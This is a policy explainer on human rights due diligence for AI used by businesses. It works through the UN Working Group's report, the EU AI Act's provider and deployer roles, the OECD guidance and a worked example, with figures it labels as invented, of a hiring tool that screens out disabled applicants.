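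Applying it is much harder. If the assistant drops disabled candidates, the cause could lie in the model's training, the software firm's changes, the retailer's instructions or a combination, and each company may have records of only its own part. The Working Group focuses on narrow AI, so its report offers little help here. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology, began work in July 2026 on products that companies customise or fine-tune from general models. It plans to publish a practical due diligence guide in early 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative.

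The office's companion report on technology companies, A/HRC/59/32, addresses companies that implement AI as well as those that develop it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Like the Working Group, the office recommends due diligence, grievance mechanisms and engagement with affected people. The report also draws attention to the often exploitative conditions of the workers who prepare data for AI. The overlap between the two reports makes sense because one company's due diligence cannot replace another's.

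At another Geneva event that July, Pria Chetty, who directs the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, said that a product can comply fully where its designers work and "still fail the community that receives it", as quoted in the organisation's *Human Rights at the drawing board*. A vendor's test on applicants in California is weak evidence of how its tool will treat applicants in Kenya. The vendor should test before selling, and the Kenyan employer should check again before using the tool.

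### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts AI incidents by these definitions and counts an employer that uses a system on other people as the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act has a separate category for companies that provide general-purpose models.

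Under Article 25, according to *Designing for Ethical AI*, a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, modifying it substantially, or changing a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information. The Working Group does not settle when a bank that retrains a purchased model becomes a developer, but these rules offer a legal answer. A retailer that starts ranking applicants with a general chatbot could also become a provider, because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

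The Act's roles do not always match the degrees of involvement in the Guiding Principles. The retailer that turned on the employment-gap filter would probably remain a deployer under the Act if the vendor had built that option into the tool, but under the Guiding Principles it would be the main cause of the harm. A company may also lack the power to do what its role requires. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who lack practical control, and finds that large imbalances remain despite the Act. A company that checks only its legal role could therefore miss harm that it should stop or remedy.

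### Remedy and the burden of proof

Remedy can include an apology, compensation, restoring what someone lost, and a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. For the rejected applicants, it might mean a new review of their applications by a person, compensation if the jobs are no longer available, and correction or withdrawal of the tool by the companies. The retailer controls the review and the vendor is better placed to fix the software, so both need to take part.

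In discussing finance and insurance, the Working Group says it repeatedly heard in consultations that people should be able to request human review of AI decisions through a grievance mechanism (paragraph 52). A later report by the UN human rights office on States' duties recommended a right to contest AI-assisted decisions, with access to human review and effective remedies (summarised in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*).

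Human review can correct a wrong decision about one person. But a reviewer who sees only one application cannot tell that the tool marks down disabled people in general. The United Nations commentary recommends analysing complaints for patterns, which helps only if enough people complain. The retailer would learn more by comparing pass rates across all applicants, including those who never complained.

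The Working Group cites the consultancy Accenture as an example of a company with its own complaints procedure (paragraph 60). Accenture lets staff and others raise concerns about its use of AI, including effects on human rights. The Working Group says this ensures that the company recognises problems early and deals with them effectively, but it relies on an outside organisation's submission and gives no figures for complaints or outcomes.

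Principle 31 provides a better test of such a procedure. The people the procedure is for should know about it and trust it. It should have clear steps, with an expected time for each, and give people fair access to information. The retailer could start by telling applicants in the rejection email that software scored them and how to ask for a review. The procedure must not undermine trade unions or stop applicants from going to court.

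In court, the person who brings a claim usually has to prove it. The Working Group recommends that States shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to businesses and public authorities (paragraph 65(o)), partly because victims find it hard to document and quantify the harm. The case for this is strong in hiring, because the companies have the scores, the settings and any test results, while the applicant has a rejection email.

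The proposal is very brief, however, and the Working Group does not say what a claimant would have to show first, or whether the burden would fall on the deployer, the developer or both. If the burden fell on the small retailer alone, the retailer would have to disprove discrimination by a model it cannot inspect. That could be harsh, although it would give buyers a strong reason to refuse tools that come without test results.

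EU law on equality at work already shifts the burden of proof in a more limited way. The claimant first has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that there was none. Employers therefore do not have to disprove every bare accusation. But an applicant who does not know that software scored the application, or how it scored other people, may be unable to establish those facts. For AI, shifting the burden of proof would also require a duty to disclose both.

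## What due diligence and stakeholder engagement require

Human rights due diligence is how a company finds out whom it might harm, acts on what it finds, checks whether that worked and tells people about it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights applies these four steps to AI in paragraphs 42 to 48. It also wants companies to ask whether each AI system's purpose is consistent with their responsibility to respect human rights.

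Many companies already assess the risks of new software, but often only the risks to themselves. For example, a retailer's hiring tool might mark down people with gaps in their employment. The retailer's risk manager estimates a 2% chance of a discrimination claim costing €500,000, an expected loss of €10,000 (all figures are invented). A proper investigation would cost €40,000, so the company keeps using the tool without investigating.

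Human rights due diligence starts with the applicants. The company assesses how many qualified people lose the chance of a job and whether that chance can be restored. Rejected applicants seldom learn that software scored them, so they seldom sue. The harm therefore looks inexpensive to a risk manager, even though it is just as severe for the applicants.

### Finding the most severe harm

The retailer first asks every department and supplier which AI systems they use, and finds four. The Working Group tells businesses to focus on severity, so the table compares the four systems by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether the retailer can undo it.

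| System | Possible harm | People affected per year (invented) | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Disabled applicants lose the chance of a job | 20,000 applicants | Rarely, once it has filled the job |
| Shift-scheduling software | Unstable pay and too little rest | 3,000 employees | Partly, since it can repay wages but not lost rest |
| Customer chatbot | Wrong answers about refunds | 200,000 customers | Usually, by paying the refund |
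| Stock forecasting | Little direct effect on people | Few | Yes |

The retailer addresses the hiring tool first, even though the chatbot reaches ten times as many people, because a wrongly refused refund does less harm and is easy to correct. No formula produces this ranking, so the retailer has to use its judgement. The scheduling software would move to the top if it left delivery drivers too tired to drive safely. The ranking only sets the order of work, so the retailer still has to deal with the chatbot.

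Next, the retailer looks at last year's applications. Applicants can say on a separate, voluntary form whether they have a disability, and 2,000 of the 20,000 said they did.

| Applicants (invented figures) | Number | Passed by the tool | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, gap of over a year | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Disabled, no such gap | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Others, gap of over a year | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
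| Others, no such gap | 16,200 | 8,100 | 50% |

Overall, the tool passed 30% of disabled applicants and 46% of the others. The ratio is 0.65, well below the 0.8 that serves as a warning sign in the United States. The vendor could truthfully say that its software takes no account of disability, since it treats a gap the same way whoever has it. The pass rates differ because half of the disabled applicants have a gap, compared with a tenth of the others.

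A low selection rate does not prove that the tool rejected people who could do the job, so the retailer's recruiters read a random 100 of the 900 rejected applications from disabled people with gaps. They find that 44 meet the advertised requirements, which suggests that the tool turned away about 400 qualified disabled people in a year.

Real data would be harder to interpret because many people don't disclose a disability to an employer. Samples may also be small. A shop with 40 applicants, three of them disabled, would learn little from percentages and would do better to read the applications. The Working Group also wants companies to keep reassessing, particularly when they bring in new systems or their circumstances change, so the retailer should repeat the test after a major update from the vendor.

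### Fixing, pausing or stopping

The retailer should pause automatic rejections at once, because it fills more jobs every week and cannot easily reopen them. It can then ask the vendor to remove the penalty for gaps and run the new version on the same 20,000 applications. If, for example, this version passes 47% of disabled applicants and 50% of the others, a ratio of 0.94, and a fresh sample of rejections contains few qualified people, the retailer could reasonably resume using the tool, with recruiters checking some of the rejections. If the vendor refuses to change the tool, or the ratio barely changes, the retailer should stop using it to reject people.

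It helps to set these conditions before seeing the results, because a manager who already knows how much time the tool saves will find reasons to accept a ratio of 0.7.

The retailer also has to address past harm. The old version rejected 2,520 people with long gaps, including 1,620 who had not reported a disability, some of whom may have been caring for children or relatives. The retailer should offer all 2,520 a new review by a person.

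The Working Group says businesses should consult the people who may be affected when taking such action, but it gives no threshold for an acceptable result and no test for when to stop. The company must therefore make the hardest decision itself, after it has already paid for the tool.

### Tracking and communicating

The Working Group asks for follow-up using targets and both quantitative and qualitative indicators. The retailer could compare selection rates every three months, count how often recruiters overrule the tool, and record how many of the 2,520 people got an interview after all. By talking to applicants, it would also learn of problems that don't show up in these figures, such as a review request form that doesn't work with a screen reader. The number of managers who have attended AI training is a poor indicator because it measures the company's effort rather than what happens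 to applicants.

Companies need not communicate through a formal report, but the Working Group wants the information to be clear, accurate, timely and accessible, with special attention to groups at higher risk. The retailer could publish the selection rates before and after the fix and write to everyone entitled to a new review, since a statement in its annual report about its commitment to responsible AI would not help them.

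### What makes engagement meaningful

Stakeholder engagement is two-way consultation with the people a company's decisions affect or may affect, or with their representatives. To be meaningful, it has to happen while the company can still change its plans. The people consulted need enough information to form a view, and the company should tell them what it did with their answers.

Telling applicants that software will score their CVs is not engagement, because they have no way to respond. User testing is not enough either. Ten disabled volunteers who test the application page may make it easier to use, but nobody has asked them whether employment gaps should count against people, or whether the retailer should score CVs at all. IBM's practice seems to fall between user testing and full engagement. The Working Group reports that IBM involved stakeholders in testing and refining hiring tools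 for fairness, but does not say who they were or whether they could have persuaded the company to drop a tool.

Job applicants are hard to consult because they rarely have an organisation that represents them and may apply only once. The retailer could approach disability organisations, pay them for their time, and contact people it recently rejected. It should also involve its staff representatives, but they represent people who were hired.

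In the Working Group's best example, the food delivery company Just Eat signed a collective agreement for its existing workers in 2021. The agreement was the first in Spain to give workers rights to information about algorithms and AI, and it created an algorithm commission to pass on information and supervise changes to the algorithms.

A permanent body suits this kind of work better than a single consultation before launch. Delivery software can assign orders to riders, so a small change in its settings may cut a rider's income months after everyone has agreed to the system. A commission can ask about each change and compare the company's explanation with what riders report. Since 2021, Spanish labour law has also required employers to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions, so Just Eat's workers did not depend entirely on the company's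 goodwill for basic information.

The Working Group's sources, a submission from a Spanish union confederation and a press release from Just Eat, are good evidence that the agreement exists, but not of how well the commission works. The Working Group does not say whether the commission can block a change, how often it meets or whether it has ever altered an algorithm. If the commission can only listen to explanations, it provides little more than notice.

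### Using AI to do the due diligence

Some companies now use AI to screen their business partners for human rights problems. In paragraph 53, the Working Group accepts that such systems can be a starting point, especially for small firms that cannot afford compliance staff. But it says companies cannot outsource certain responsibilities, including stakeholder engagement.

Suppose the retailer buys software that rates 2,000 suppliers by searching news stories, court records and campaigners' reports. A factory whose workers are afraid to complain, in a country without a free press, will appear in few of these sources and may get a good rating. A factory with better conditions may get a worse rating because its union talks to journalists. If the retailer then moves its orders to the first factory, its due diligence has made things worse.

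The Working Group tells companies to check how representative the training data is, test for bias, introduce the system gradually, deliberately try to make it fail, and keep people in charge. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot supply information that nobody has recorded. Someone has to get that information by talking to the workers, preferably away from their managers. The screening software also belongs on the retailer's own inventory, since a supplier's employees can lose their jobs because of a bad rating.

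### The evidence behind the advice

The Working Group illustrates its steps with company examples but reports no measured effect on anyone's rights for any of them. It says that IBM's work with stakeholders improved the performance of its hiring tools, but it gives no figures, and its source is a submission from the Optim.ai Foundation. IBM is also a major AI developer, with far more expertise than most of the businesses this advice is for. H&M Group regularly reviews its AI products after deployment, according to the submission that describes its checklist, but the Working Group reports no results. For Pfizer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Adecco, it cites only statements of principles.

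Before-and-after selection rates, or the number of decisions a company reversed, would be much better evidence. The four steps could still be right without such figures, because a company can hardly fix a harm it has not looked for. But these examples don't show whether a checklist like H&M's reduces harm, or which step would be the best use of a small firm's money.

### Deciding not to deploy

In paragraph 64, the Working Group says certain AI systems are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" and calls for international red lines. Its list includes remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. It also recommends that States prohibit deploying AI systems that cannot comply with human rights standards.

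The report's twelve recommendations to businesses, in paragraph 66, cover policies, due diligence, training, tenders and board oversight, but they don't include a recommendation not to deploy a system. A shop considering live facial recognition at its doors, as Bunnings once did, would conclude from paragraph 64 that it should not go ahead, but from paragraph 66 that it should assess the impact and ask for consent.

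The UN General Assembly had already been more direct in March 2024, when it adopted a resolution on AI with a pledge to "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law (Nover, 2024).

The Guiding Principles imply a duty not to deploy, since a company that cannot prevent a harm it would cause must avoid the activity. The Working Group may have thought this obvious, but it should have stated it, because a company that has spent months on an assessment will tend to treat the finished document as permission. Some tools are not worth assessing in such detail. If a vendor offers the retailer software that judges candidates' honesty from their facial expressions, the judgements would be just as arbitrary even if every group were selected at the same rate.

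### The dispute over voluntary standards

*OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, provides much of the practical detail that the Working Group left out. It is voluntary and covers companies that develop or use AI. Its six steps are the Working Group's four, plus putting responsible conduct into company policy at the start and providing or cooperating in remedy at the end. The Guiding Principles also call for both of these additions, so a company can follow the two standards together.

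The OECD also lists, for each step, the matching provisions in other AI risk frameworks, so a company that already uses one of these frameworks can see what it is missing. The OECD says the most common gaps are stakeholder engagement and remedy.

Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation working across Southeast Asia, rejects the whole approach. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco (2026) argues that the language of risk places human rights alongside ordinary business uncertainties, so that violations become probabilities for companies to manage or even accept. Linis-Dinco objects to the OECD's promise that responsible AI brings "competitive advantage", criticises the guidance for not mentioning data labellers in countries such as the Philippines, who earn $1 to $3 an hour, and calls for binding global legislation.

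The objection is partly unfair, because risk in the OECD's due diligence standards means risk to people, not to the company. But Linis-Dinco is right about the commercial argument. Managers who expect respecting rights to pay for itself will stop doing it when it doesn't, as the retailer's risk manager did.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that had lobbied for a stronger text, is less dismissive than some other critics. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the guidance for failing to list the many harms AI can do or to address repressive governments' use of AI. It still recommends that campaigners use the guidance to show that the OECD supports their demands for victims' rights, stakeholder engagement and remedy.

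The case for voluntary guidance is that companies can use it now, in any country, without waiting for governments to agree on a law. *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the Portuguese university centre NOVA BHRE, calls the guidance a useful tool for companies looking for a framework. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) stresses that it helps firms operating under several countries' laws. AusNCP is Australia's National Contact Point, one of the offices that governments run to handle complaints under the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies. These offices can mediate and publish their findings but cannot impose fines.

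The same dispute has reached the UN. In *UN Human Rights Council 59*, its statement in the debate on the Working Group's report, the UK Government says it expects all businesses to carry out human rights due diligence, which falls short of requiring it. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has called voluntary measures insufficient, according to a UN Human Rights Council document. Talks on a binding treaty for business and human rights have been slow. The Council set up the negotiating group in 2014, and the group was still negotiating at its tenth session a decade later, according to the Council's *IGWG on TNCs and OBEs Draft report on the 10th session* (2024).

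The argument for binding rules is the stronger one for harms like the hiring tool's, where the victims don't know what happened and the company saves money by not looking. A law would give the risk manager a reason to investigate, though New York's experience with bias audits shows that it would not guarantee good due diligence.

### What EU law requires

The law firm Freshfields points out that the EU AI Act and the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive impose binding duties that cover some AI risks. Neither law covers every business that uses AI.

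Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if things go wrong, and notify the authorities of the results. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to carry out the assessment, even though the Act classes recruitment as high-risk. It has lighter duties, including human oversight and telling applicants and workers' representatives about the system.

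The assessment also differs from what the Working Group recommends because Article 27 does not require involving affected groups, although the Act's preamble suggests it. The Working Group adds that there are no clearly defined red lines, even after an assessment.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so companies should check which date now applies to them.

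The due diligence directive is closer to the Guiding Principles because it requires companies to identify and address harm in their own operations and supply chains. It once covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to raise those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, postpone compliance until July 2029, and drop the EU-wide rules on civil liability. With 3,000 employees, the retailer falls outside both the directive and Article 27. Equality and data protection law still apply to it, but neither EU measure requires it to carry out the four steps.

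### Human Rights Council resolution 63/15

On 6 October 2026, the Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI's effects on human rights. Unlike the Working Group's report, the resolution comes from the Council's member governments, which adopted it without a vote. Legal scholar Yuval Shany explains in *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, that the preamble refers to the Guiding Principles and calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessments to help States and businesses address the harm AI does. It also supports meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies.

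Council resolutions do not bind companies, so the resolution does not make due diligence a legal duty for them, but it makes it harder for governments that joined the consensus to dismiss AI due diligence as a campaigners' demand. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society organisations praise the resolution's recognition of environmental harm and of economic and social rights, but regret that it does not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance, one of the uses for which the Working Group wanted red lines.
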